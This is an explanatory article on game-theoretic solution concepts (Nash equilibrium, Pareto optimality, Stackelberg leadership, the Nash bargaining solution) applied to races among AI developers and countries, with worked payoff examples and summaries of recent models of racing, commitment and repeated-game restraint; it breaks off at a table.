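# Nash, Pareto, Stackelberg and cooperative solutions in bargaining among AI developers, governments, firms and AI systems

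## Nash, Pareto, Stackelberg and cooperative solutions defined

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Mathematicians at Princeton University and the RAND Corporation, a research centre funded by the US Air Force, developed much of it in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues recall in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994) that the American military provided most of the early funding because it wanted help with problems such as missile defence and duels between fighter planes. Economists adopted the theory later, and it has since spread to biology, arms control and the study of voting.

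Developers of advanced AI systems face choices of this kind. How much time a developer can spend on safety testing depends partly on how much its rivals spend. A government that writes rules for AI has to guess how developers will respond, and a firm that wants access to a model has to agree on a price with its owner. AI systems now also make and accept offers on people's behalf, a role that game theorists described with people and firms in mind.

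Game theorists predict how a game will end in different ways, depending on how the players can act. Nash equilibrium applies when each player chooses independently. Stackelberg equilibrium applies when one player can commit to a choice before the others move. Cooperative solutions, such as the Nash bargaining solution, apply when the players can make binding agreements. Pareto optimality is a property an outcome can have, not a prediction that players will reach it.

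### Players, actions, payoffs and best responses

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs. John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) set out the form that most later writers use, in which a finite number of players each have a finite list of actions and receive a payoff for every combination of the players' actions. The payoff is a number that expresses how much the player likes the result, all things considered. It can reflect profit, safety and even dislike of a rival.

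Two AI developers, Row and Column, each choose between Careful (C), which means holding a system back until the safety work on it is done, and Fast (F), which means building and releasing at full speed. Each outcome is written as two letters with Row's choice first, so CF means Row is careful and Column is fast. Payoffs are listed in the same order.

| Game | CC | CF | FC | FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
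| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The numbers are inventions, kept small so that the arithmetic stays easy. For most of what follows only their order matters.

Albert Tucker, who supervised Nash's thesis, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, when a Stanford psychologist asked him to give a seminar. In the version with two AI developers, each one's best outcome is to be the only one moving fast, followed by both being careful, then both moving fast, and finally being the only careful one.

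The stag hunt is named after hunters who can bring down a stag only as a group, while each can catch a hare alone. Here, a developer that is fast when the other is not gets 3 instead of 4, so its only reason to be fast is the fear that the other will be. Chicken is named after the game in which two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping that the other swerves. A developer does best when it alone is fast, but if both are fast, both get their worst outcome.

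A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Row finds its best response by holding Column's choice fixed and comparing its own two payoffs. In the dilemma, Fast gives Row 4 rather than 3 if Column is careful, and 2 rather than 1 if Column is fast, so Fast is Row's best response to either choice. In the stag hunt, the best response is to copy the other developer, and in chicken it is to do the opposite.

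### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Each player's choice is therefore a best response to the others' choices. Nash introduced the idea in a two-page note, *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (January 1950), and developed it in a longer paper in 1951.

One can find the equilibria of a small game by checking, at each outcome, whether any player would gain by changing only their own choice. In the dilemma, Row would gain by leaving CC (4 instead of 3) or CF (2 instead of 1), and Column would gain by leaving FC (2 instead of 1). At FF, a developer that switched to Careful would drop from 2 to 1. So FF is the only equilibrium, at least when the developers play once and have no future dealings to protect. Nash's 1951 paper contains the same game without the name. In his version, mutual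 restraint gives each player 1, a lone defector wins 10 while the other loses 10, and the only equilibrium leaves both at −1.

The stag hunt has two equilibria, CC and FF, because a developer that switches strategy on its own from either one loses 1. Chicken also has two, CF and FC, and in each one developer races while the other gives way.

Some games have no equilibrium if every player must pick a single action. Nash therefore let players randomise, and proved that every finite game then has at least one equilibrium. The proof uses a rule that adjusts any set of probabilities by shifting some of each player's weight towards actions that would give a higher payoff than the player's current mix. Brouwer's theorem, a result from topology, guarantees that such a rule leaves at least one set of probabilities unchanged. That set is an equilibrium because no player has a better action to shift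 towards.

If the developers can randomise, the stag hunt has a third equilibrium, in which each is careful half the time and gets an average payoff of 2.5. Chicken also gains a third equilibrium, in which each is fast with probability one third and gets an average payoff of about 2.67, and they collide one time in nine. This is the only equilibrium of chicken in which both developers use the same strategy and get the same average payoff.

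Nash used the word "solution" more strictly than many of his successors. He called a game solvable only if combining any equilibrium strategy of one player with any equilibrium strategy of the other always gives another equilibrium. The dilemma passes trivially because it has only one equilibrium. The stag hunt fails because Careful belongs to one equilibrium and Fast to another. If Row aims at the first and Column at the second, they end up at CF, where Row gets a payoff of 1. Chicken also fails, and there such a mismatch can produce the collision. One of Nash's own unsolvable examples has an equilibrium worth 1 and 2 to the players and another worth 2 and 1. He noted that "empirical tests" showed a tendency towards one of the two, although the definition of equilibrium does not determine which.

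### Pareto optimality

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change can make one party better off without making another worse off. The economist Vilfredo Pareto arrived at the idea while trying to prove that free competition serves a society well. Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, traces it to an 1894 article in which Pareto added up different people's satisfactions after converting them into amounts of a single good. His colleagues Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's satisfactions can't be added because they are not quantities of the same kind.

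Pareto accepted this and reworked the argument around a weaker test that needs no adding. In the mature version, from his 1906 textbook, a society is at its maximum when any small move away from its position pleases some members and displeases others. Ehrgott (2012) quotes the textbook at length in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization* and traces the term "Pareto 'optimum'" to a book that the economist Ian Little published in 1950.

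Because the Pareto test does not add payoffs across players, it does not assess how they are divided. In the prisoner's dilemma, CC is Pareto-optimal, but so are CF and FC, where one developer gets 4 and the other 1, because any move away from CF, for example, hurts Column. Only FF fails, since CC is better for both. In chicken, too, only the collision fails. In the stag hunt, only CC passes.

According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell objected early on that an economy has infinitely many Pareto-optimal allocations, and that being one of them does not make an allocation the best for society. Pareto optimality means only that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

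An outcome can be Pareto-optimal without being an equilibrium, or the reverse. In the dilemma, CC is Pareto-optimal and both developers prefer it to FF, where they end up, but each would deviate from it. FF in the dilemma is the best-known equilibrium that is not Pareto-optimal, but FF in the stag hunt may be more instructive, because there neither developer is tempted to exploit a careful rival. Both can remain at 2 each, knowing that 4 each is available and would be stable if they reached it, because neither has a reason to move first alone.

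### Stackelberg equilibrium

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied what happens when one firm moves first in a market with few sellers. His 1934 book, translated as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), includes the case of a duopoly, a market with two sellers, in which one firm may lead and the other adjust to it.

*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) sets out the modern definition of a Stackelberg solution for two players. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower gives its best response. The leader anticipates this, so it works out the follower's best response to each possible commitment and chooses the commitment that gives the leader the highest payoff.

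If Row leads in the dilemma, Column will be fast whatever Row does. Row therefore chooses between 1 (Careful) and 2 (Fast), and the result is FF again, so Row gains nothing by leading. Row would do better if it could bind itself to the rule "careful if and only if you are", because Column would then be choosing between 3 and 2. In the stag hunt, Column copies Row, so Row commits to Careful and both get 4. The commitment removes the fear that made FF possible, which benefits Column as much as Row. In chicken, Row commits to Fast. Column then has to choose between 2 (Careful) and 0 (Fast), so it chooses Careful, and Row gets 4 while Column gets 2.

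The value of moving first therefore depends on the game. Moving first gains nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, benefits both sides in the stag hunt, and benefits the leader at the other side's expense in chicken. Chicken also suggests why two would-be leaders are dangerous, since they get 0 each if both commit to Fast. Egbert, Sedlarski and Todorov stress in *Foundations of Contemporary Economics* that, in von Stackelberg's theory, a market with a few large firms rarely settles into a stable equilibrium.

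*Strategic moves and commitment*, a chapter on strategy in behavioural economics, says that a move counts as a commitment only if the other side can observe it and the player cannot undo it. The chapter's example is a driver in a game of chicken who removes the steering wheel. If the other driver cannot see this, anyone could claim to have done it, and if the wheel can be put back, the first driver can still swerve. The observation need not be perfect, though. Kerschbamer argues that a first mover keeps some advantage as long as better information about the first move is worth something to the later mover, which it usually is.

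A mere threat is weaker because the player who makes it may not want to carry it out. Suppose that Column, moving second in chicken, announces that it will go fast no matter what. If Row believes this, Row's best response is to be careful, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. But if Row goes fast anyway, Column gets 2 by being careful and 0 by going fast, so it would be foolish to carry out its threat. Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash and John Harsanyi, excluded such cases by introducing subgame-perfect equilibrium, which allows only threats and promises that would be worth carrying out whenever they came due. The Stackelberg outcome meets this requirement, and the economist Eric Maskin, in a comment on the translation of von Stackelberg's book, credits the model with anticipating Selten's idea by many years.

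In each of the three developer games, the outcome with a leader is one of the game's existing Nash equilibria. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows more generally that, in any two-player game without coincidental ties, if the leader's best possible commitment is to a single action, that action and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium.

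A leader can do better by committing to probabilities than by committing to a single action. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives an example in which the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. With the leader's payoff listed first, Up yields (1, 1) against Left and (3, 0) against Right, while Down yields (0, 0) against Left and (2, 1) against Right. Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so without commitment the players choose Up and Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower chooses Right and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to tossing a fair coin between Up and Down, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, and the leader averages 2.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. Theorists call an equilibrium with this tie-breaking rule a strong Stackelberg equilibrium,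 and *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* describes it as the version researchers use most.

### Agreements that bind, and the Nash bargaining solution

So far, the two developers cannot sign a contract. Harsanyi, speaking at the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded, put the distinction between cooperative and non-cooperative games first among Nash's contributions. Players can make enforceable agreements in a cooperative game but not in a non-cooperative one, where an agreement holds only if each party still wants to keep it when the time comes. Nash imagined an umpire who enforces the players' agreements.

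A game is cooperative if the players can make binding agreements, whether or not they are friendly. Friendliness affects the payoffs instead. Suppose each developer in the dilemma values the other's payoff at some fraction of its own. If that fraction is above one half, Careful is each developer's best response to whatever the other does, and they end at CC. The game is still non-cooperative, because nothing binds them. Two firms that detest each other are in a cooperative game if a court will enforce their contract.

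Stackelberg games are hard to classify as cooperative or non-cooperative because the leader can bind itself, but the two players cannot bind each other. Theorists usually treat these games as non-cooperative by writing the leader's commitment into the rules as a first move. Conitzer accepts that this works formally but argues that commitment still deserves study in its own right.

Where agreements do bind, it is no longer in doubt whether the developers can reach CC. They can. What they have to settle is which of the available agreements to sign, and that depends on what happens if they sign none. The payoffs in that event are the disagreement point. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed that two bargainers will settle on the agreement that maximises

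(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' payoffs under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ their payoffs at the disagreement point. In words, each party's gain from the deal, multiplied together. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) Nash reached his solution by two routes, one from axioms and the other from a model of the negotiation as a non-cooperative game.

In the dilemma, the natural disagreement point is the equilibrium, 2, 2. The solution is CC, which gives each side a gain of 1 and a product of 1. CF and FC leave one party worse off than no deal, so that party would refuse them. In the stag hunt, the solution starting from 2, 2 is also CC, with gains of 2 each. Chicken has no single equilibrium, so the analyst has to choose the disagreement point. If it is the collision at 0, 0, the solution is CC at 3, 3, because its product is 9 and the product for CF or FC is 8. The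 formula determines the payoffs but not how the parties reach them, so the developers could also toss a coin over who may be fast, which gives each an average of 3 from payoffs of 4 and 2.

The disagreement point strongly affects the result of this formula. Suppose Row has protected itself, so that if talks fail in chicken it gets 2 and Column still gets 0. The solution then moves from 3, 3 to 4, 2, which gives Row the same payoff it would get by moving first.

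In Nash's example, Bill and Jack each own a few objects, which they value differently, and they can barter but have no money. The solution has Bill give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, which would raise the sum of the gains from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56. Nash could ignore the sum because Bill's and Jack's gains are not measured in the same units, a point Pantaleoni and Barone had made to Pareto half a century earlier. Doubling every number on Jack's side would double every product, so the same deal would still have the highest one. Where both parties can pay in money and value it in proportion to the amount, the rule splits the profit equally.

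Readers regularly confuse the Nash bargaining solution with the Nash equilibrium, partly because Nash published both within four months in 1950. But the two need different information and can give opposite answers. Finding an equilibrium requires knowing the actions open to each player, and assumes that no contract will hold. The bargaining solution depends only on the payoffs the parties could agree on and the payoffs if they fail to agree, and it assumes that the contract will hold. In the dilemma, the equilibrium is 2, 2 and the bargaining solution is 3, 3, so saying that two developers will "reach the Nash solution" leaves unclear whether they will race.

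With three or more parties, subgroups can make their own deals, so theorists use other cooperative solutions, such as the core and the Shapley value. The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by leaving. The Shapley value divides the gains according to each party's average contribution.

The table collects the answers for the three games. It leaves out the equilibria in which the developers randomise.

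| Game | Nash equilibria | Pareto-optimal outcomes | Stackelberg equilibrium, Row leading | Nash bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | FF (2, 2) | CC, CF, FC | FF (2, 2) | CC (3, 3), from 2, 2 |
| Stag hunt | CC (4, 4) and FF (2, 2) | CC | CC (4, 4) | CC (4, 4), from 2, 2 |
| Chicken | CF (2, 4) and FC (4, 2) | CC, CF, FC | FC (4, 2) | 3, 3, from 0, 0 |

Choosing the right column requires knowing the payoffs, whether a developer can commit publicly, and whether anyone would enforce an agreement.

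### What the concepts assume

All four concepts treat each player as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. But an AI developer is a company whose board, investors and research staff may disagree about how much a delay is worth, and a government is a collection of agencies. An analyst who gives such a player a payoff of 3 is assuming that its members have settled their differences or that one of them decides.

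The players also have to know their own payoffs and the other side's. Pareto optimality is a partial exception, because only whoever judges the outcome has to know them. *Game Theory*, an encyclopedia article, uses the standard term complete information for a game in which everyone knows the rules and everyone else's payoffs. In the stag hunt, careful is Row's better choice only if Column is careful with a probability above one half. If Row has stag-hunt payoffs but thinks the chance is above one half that Column has those of the dilemma, and so will certainly be fast, Row should be fast too. Column may actually have the same payoffs as Row, and the two will then race although both would rather not.

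The list of actions must also be known and complete. Careful and Fast are two points on a long scale, and real developers can also merge, lobby for regulation, share safety research or publish a rival's weaknesses. Adding one action can change an equilibrium, as adding the conditional rule did for the leader in the dilemma.

Nash acknowledged that his bargaining theory was idealised. It assumes two highly rational individuals who are equally skilled at bargaining, can each compare their own desires accurately, and fully know each other's tastes. His equilibrium concept can rest on weaker assumptions. According to Kuhn and colleagues, his 1950 doctoral thesis gives two interpretations of equilibrium that he never published elsewhere. The first is the familiar prediction of what rational players would do. In the second, which he called "mass action", large populations play the game repeatedly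 and learn from experience which choices work best, so nobody needs to understand the whole game. Mass action may suit drivers or shoppers, but it is harder to apply to the handful of companies at the frontier of AI, whose largest decisions may come only once. Analysis of these companies therefore has to rely mostly on the first interpretation, which assumes rational and well-informed players.

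## The race to build AI first as a single-move game

Companies and governments keep building AI systems that many of their own experts call dangerous. The usual explanation is that if they don't, somebody else will. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher calls this the standard reply to students who ask why the work goes on. People who give it often add that AI companies, or the United States and China, are in a prisoner's dilemma.

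If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back. If a developer races only because it doubts that its rivals will hold back, it is in a stag hunt. Which game it is depends on how much a lead is worth and how dangerous the race is.

### Two countries and one choice

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) put both quantities into a small model in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, two countries, with the United States and China as the main example, try to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The authors use this term to mean AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

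Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between Baseline and Accelerated. Accelerating means going faster by giving less priority to reducing risk. The first country to get AGI receives A, and the other receives B, which is still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of misuse, war or an AI system that nobody controls.

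Suppose the rival stays at Baseline. A country that also stays at Baseline expects ½A + ½B, and one that accelerates expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating therefore changes its payoff by

(½ − x)(A − B) − c

The first part, the racing gain, is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by how much better it is to come first than second. Accelerated is the best response to Baseline only if the racing gain is larger than c.

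If the rival accelerates, Baseline gives xA + (1 − x)B − c and Accelerated gives ½A + ½B − c. Both include the cost c because the rival's acceleration imposes it on both countries, whatever the other country does. The difference is the racing gain alone, so accelerating is always the best response.

Both countries would nevertheless gain by slowing down together. Each has an even chance of coming first whether both accelerate or both stay at Baseline, so moving together from Accelerated to Baseline would save each of them c.

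If the racing gain exceeds c, each country's best response is Accelerated, whatever the other chooses, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds the racing gain, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to choose Baseline and also for both to choose Accelerated. This game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

To illustrate the switch with invented numbers, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = ¼, so the racing gain is ¼ × 80 = 20. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a low and a high value of c.

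| Cost c | Both at Baseline | It accelerates alone | Rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

A country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to accelerate if the cost is 10, because a payoff of 70 is better than 60. If the cost is 30, it prefers to hold back too.

When c is 30, a country does better to choose Baseline if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. In general, the required probability is the racing gain divided by c, so if c rose to 100, a probability above one fifth would be enough. A worse catastrophe makes cooperation easier in this model, because a country needs less confidence in its rival to justify holding back. But a country that is sure its rival will accelerate has no reason to hold back, however large c is.

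Some of these results depend on simplifications, such as a cost c that is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Suppose instead that c is 10 when one country accelerates and 35 when both do. Accelerating alone still yields 70, but joining a rival that is already accelerating now yields 25, less than the 30 from staying at Baseline, so the game becomes chicken. The report's appendix treats chicken as unrealistic because, with a fixed cost, it would require the slower country to be more likely to win. However, Abraham and colleagues' list of changes that could alter the game includes a cost that rises when a second country joins the race.

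The countries are also identical. Suppose instead that one is ahead, so that it would come first 70 per cent of the time if both accelerated but only half the time if both slowed. By slowing together, it would lose 0.2 × 80 = 16. With c at 10, it would be 6 worse off overall and would refuse, even though its rival would gain 26. The rival could pay it to agree, but they would need someone to enforce the contract.

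Finally, the model assumes that one of the countries is certain to build AGI, so it omits the option of not building it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### Why more competitors may mean less safety

More than two companies are competing to build AI, and companies do most of the building. Most models of their race are based on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. Only one team succeeds, and the danger depends on how careful that team was. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* summarizes the central result, which is that each team can rationally cut its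 own safety to win, even though this raises the chance of a calamity in which nobody wins.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger can increase with more teams and with more enmity, meaning how much teams mind losing to each other. To their surprise, they also found that the risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This may be because a team that knows it is level with a rival can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead.

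This seems to conflict with the RAND report's recommendation that countries share information and verify each other's commitments, but the two concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and his co-authors consider knowledge of how capable each team is, while verification in the RAND model would show which pace a rival has chosen. An inspection regime might well reveal both, in which case it could make the race safer or more dangerous.

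Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of a catastrophe that hits everyone, which they call "doom". They find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed and doom becomes more likely.

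Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why labs might race harder when there are more of them. Each lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates, and that part shrinks as the number of labs grows. Each additional lab is also one more rival from which the others can take the prize. In a worked scenario, each lab puts 11 per cent of its computing power into making AI more capable when there are two labs, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, when there are four. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose 50 per cent, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages.

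One of the three economists had earlier reached the opposite result. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that a contest between two players is the most reckless when players value winning little compared with survival. In its model, the probability of a catastrophe depends only on the player with the fewest restrictions on its technology. All players choose the same level of restriction in equilibrium, so any player that loosens its restrictions raises the danger by the full amount. Doing so also improves its chance of winning, by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This fraction falls from ¼ for two players to 2/9 for three and 3/16 for four, because being slightly stronger makes less difference when there are more rivals. A player's loss from being wiped out does not shrink in the same way.

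The models disagree because they make different assumptions about how much danger one more reckless lab adds. In Gan's main version, each lab's contribution to the danger shrinks as the number of labs grows, so each has less reason to hold back. When Gan instead holds the danger from each lab constant, the pressure to race no longer necessarily rises with every new entrant. Total risk still increases in every case calculated, up to five labs, because more labs could cause an accident. Competition plausibly makes AI less safe, but this is not a general result about races.

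### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI when market size is below a critical level, but keep racing above that level even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

Dziuda explained why in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three firms each have a one-third chance at a prize worth 90, and a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 200. Each firm expects 30 − 40 = −10, so all three would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out gives up the expected 30 and still faces the risk of catastrophe. It would do better by leaving only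 if its exit cut the probability of catastrophe from 20 per cent to below 5 per cent.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the same critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because they can then work on safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a small market.

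Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion by letting players choose when to deploy AGI. A player can wait while safety work progresses, but gets almost nothing if its rival deploys first. A catastrophe harms both players equally, whichever of them caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A larger catastrophe therefore makes deployment worth less without making anyone wait longer. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Liability equal to twice the loss each player suffers would eliminate this region, as would sharing enough of the winner's prize. The harm also cancels out in the RAND model once the rival has accelerated. Tan attributes the different conclusions to the fact that Abraham and colleagues consider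 countries deciding whether to start a race, while in the preemption model the race is already under way. Tan's result assumes that one player's delay doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. If it did, even somewhat, the harm would no longer cancel out completely.

### Committing to caution

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a less gloomy possibility. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly commit to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

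In game theory, the cautious firm is called a Stackelberg leader. It must commit to going slowly, because once its rivals have slowed down, it would do better by speeding up again, and rivals who expected this would not have slowed down.

A commitment to caution also works only if rivals' best response is to slow down. In the RAND example with a cost of 10, a country that commits to Baseline gets 30 because its rival accelerates anyway. It would have got 50 by accelerating. With a cost of 30, the same commitment gets it 60 because the rival now prefers Baseline. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can get a more hopeful result in a competitive race because firms in their model divide resources between speed and safety, so a rival can slow down a little instead of choosing between two extremes.

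It is less certain whether rivals would slow down at all. In Gan's model, labs compete for a commercial prize, but a lab that loses still keeps something of value if there is no catastrophe. When one lab slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to slow down too. But if there are more than two labs, the rival's chance of winning also moves closer to one half, where a month's head start changes that chance the most, and this gives it a reason to speed up.

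Gan finds that, when labs start at the same pace, slight restraint by one lab slows its rivals only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps anyway, where N is the number of labs. This threshold is zero with two labs, so the rival always slows, but it rises to 3 with three labs and 8 with four. Gan's scenario has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so slight restraint by one lab doesn't change the others' pace. Greater restraint slows them somewhat, but the industry still gets much less safety than under a rule that bound every lab.

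This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for such a rule. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. That would explain why some executives warn about AI and call for regulation while spending billions on developing it. Their behavior does not show which game they are in, however, because without a rule developers would race in a prisoner's dilemma and might well race in a stag hunt.

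### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue this because they consider the race so dangerous that a state should strongly prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. They add that even a mild preference would be enough for their argument.

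Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma. They accept that it follows from the beliefs of people who favour racing, but argue that those people underestimate the risks of going fast and may overestimate the benefits of winning. They also argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. That argument needs a game where one side sees what the other has done, because neither can influence the other if both choose at once. A commitment to caution can also work in such a game.

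The RAND model helps to narrow the disagreement to what a country should do if it knows its rival will hold back. Those who think the prisoner's dilemma is the right model believe the gain from racing outweighs the added danger, so the country should take the lead. Katzke and Futerman believe the danger is greater, so it should hold back too. Both camps can agree that mutual restraint is better than a mutual race, and that a country should not hold back while its rival accelerates.

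The model implies a limit on how much risk a government would accept. With x still at one quarter, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent. If its leaders think losing the race would be as bad as a catastrophe, they should accelerate against a careful rival as long as this adds less than 25 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. If they think a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as losing, the limit falls to 2.5 points. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In this model, officials who would tolerate that risk against a rival that was holding back are in a prisoner's dilemma, largely because of how bad they think losing is compared with a catastrophe.

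No one has measured these quantities, and they are unlikely to be independent. An AI system powerful enough to give one country lasting dominance over another would also be unusually dangerous if its developers lost control of it. Raising the estimate of A − B for that reason probably means raising c too, which makes the prisoner's dilemma harder to justify by the size of the stakes alone. The prisoner's dilemma is easier to justify if AGI gives its owner a large advantage but accelerating adds little danger, or if the losing side expects something close to conquest.

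The two readings call for different remedies. In the example with a cost of 30, it may be enough for each country to verify that the other is at Baseline, because neither then wants to accelerate. With a cost of 10, a country that could see its rival holding back would accelerate. An agreement would then need a penalty larger than the 10 a country gains by accelerating alone, and someone able to impose it.

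The countries may also disagree about the danger. If one believes c is 10 and the other believes it is 30, the first will accelerate whatever the second does, and the second will accelerate in response. Inspections would only confirm to the more worried country that its rival was racing. Abraham and colleagues therefore make cooperation depend on both a shared assessment that the risks exceed the benefits of coming first and ways to verify what each side is doing.

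## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

AI developers choose how fast to work each time they train a model, and they can first see what their rivals have just done. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a developer gains nothing by holding back, because it cannot change what its rival chooses. If the game is repeated, a developer that races today may lead its rival to race for years, and that prospect can be enough to deter it.

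In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Later that month two economists published a model of whether firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Their model builds on the theory of repeated games.

### How repetition can enforce restraint

Suppose Row and Column play the prisoner's dilemma once a year with no fixed end. Both follow a rule called a grim trigger, which is to be careful until either player is fast and then to be fast forever.

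A developer that breaks the rule gets 4 instead of 3 in the first year, then 2 instead of 3 in every later year. If it values each year's payoff at a fraction δ of the previous year's, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ). This exceeds the first-year gain of 1 if δ is above one half, in which case the developer keeps to the rule. A developer that doubts whether the game will continue next year has a lower δ.

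The rule is also subgame-perfect, because carrying out its threat is in each developer's interest. Once either developer has been fast, each expects the other to be fast from then on, and Fast is the best response to Fast.

This kind of restraint is harder to sustain when cheating takes time to detect. A developer that can race for k years before its rival notices collects 4 in each of them, and the condition on δ becomes δᵏ ≥ ½. With a delay of two years, δ has to be at least 0.71, and with three years, 0.79. Restraint fails altogether if the developers know which year is the last. Neither has a reason to be careful in that year, so neither has anything to lose by being fast in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Even under the best conditions, both developers being fast every year remains an equilibrium, so repetition makes restraint possible but the developers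 still have to coordinate on it.

AI development differs from this game because the situation changes from year to year. A lead carries over, and a catastrophe could end the game. Theorists call a game dynamic when the players' actions change the situation they will face later.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a dynamic game between two firms. At every moment, each firm picks a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the state of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend) and the readiness of institutions.

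There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can occur at some rate per unit of time, called the hazard, which stays level or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate

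exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Each unit of its own capability raises the logarithm of its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it by β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, the firm behind races to catch up, while the firm in front slows down to let it, provided that safety is not too far behind. Once the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, both move at speed g and face no danger.

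Two comparisons explain when each strategy is an equilibrium, given a constant hazard λ above the threshold. If both firms pace, their profits grow at g(α − β), compared with α − β if both race. Each gives up (1 − g)(α − β) of growth but escapes the hazard, so both prefer pacing if λ is larger than that amount. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, because only its own progress slows. It benefits from slowing down alone only if λ is larger than (1 − g)α.

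When the hazard rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. Their main theorem covers equilibria in which firms respond only to current capabilities and the current threshold.

| Effective hazard | Which of the two strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
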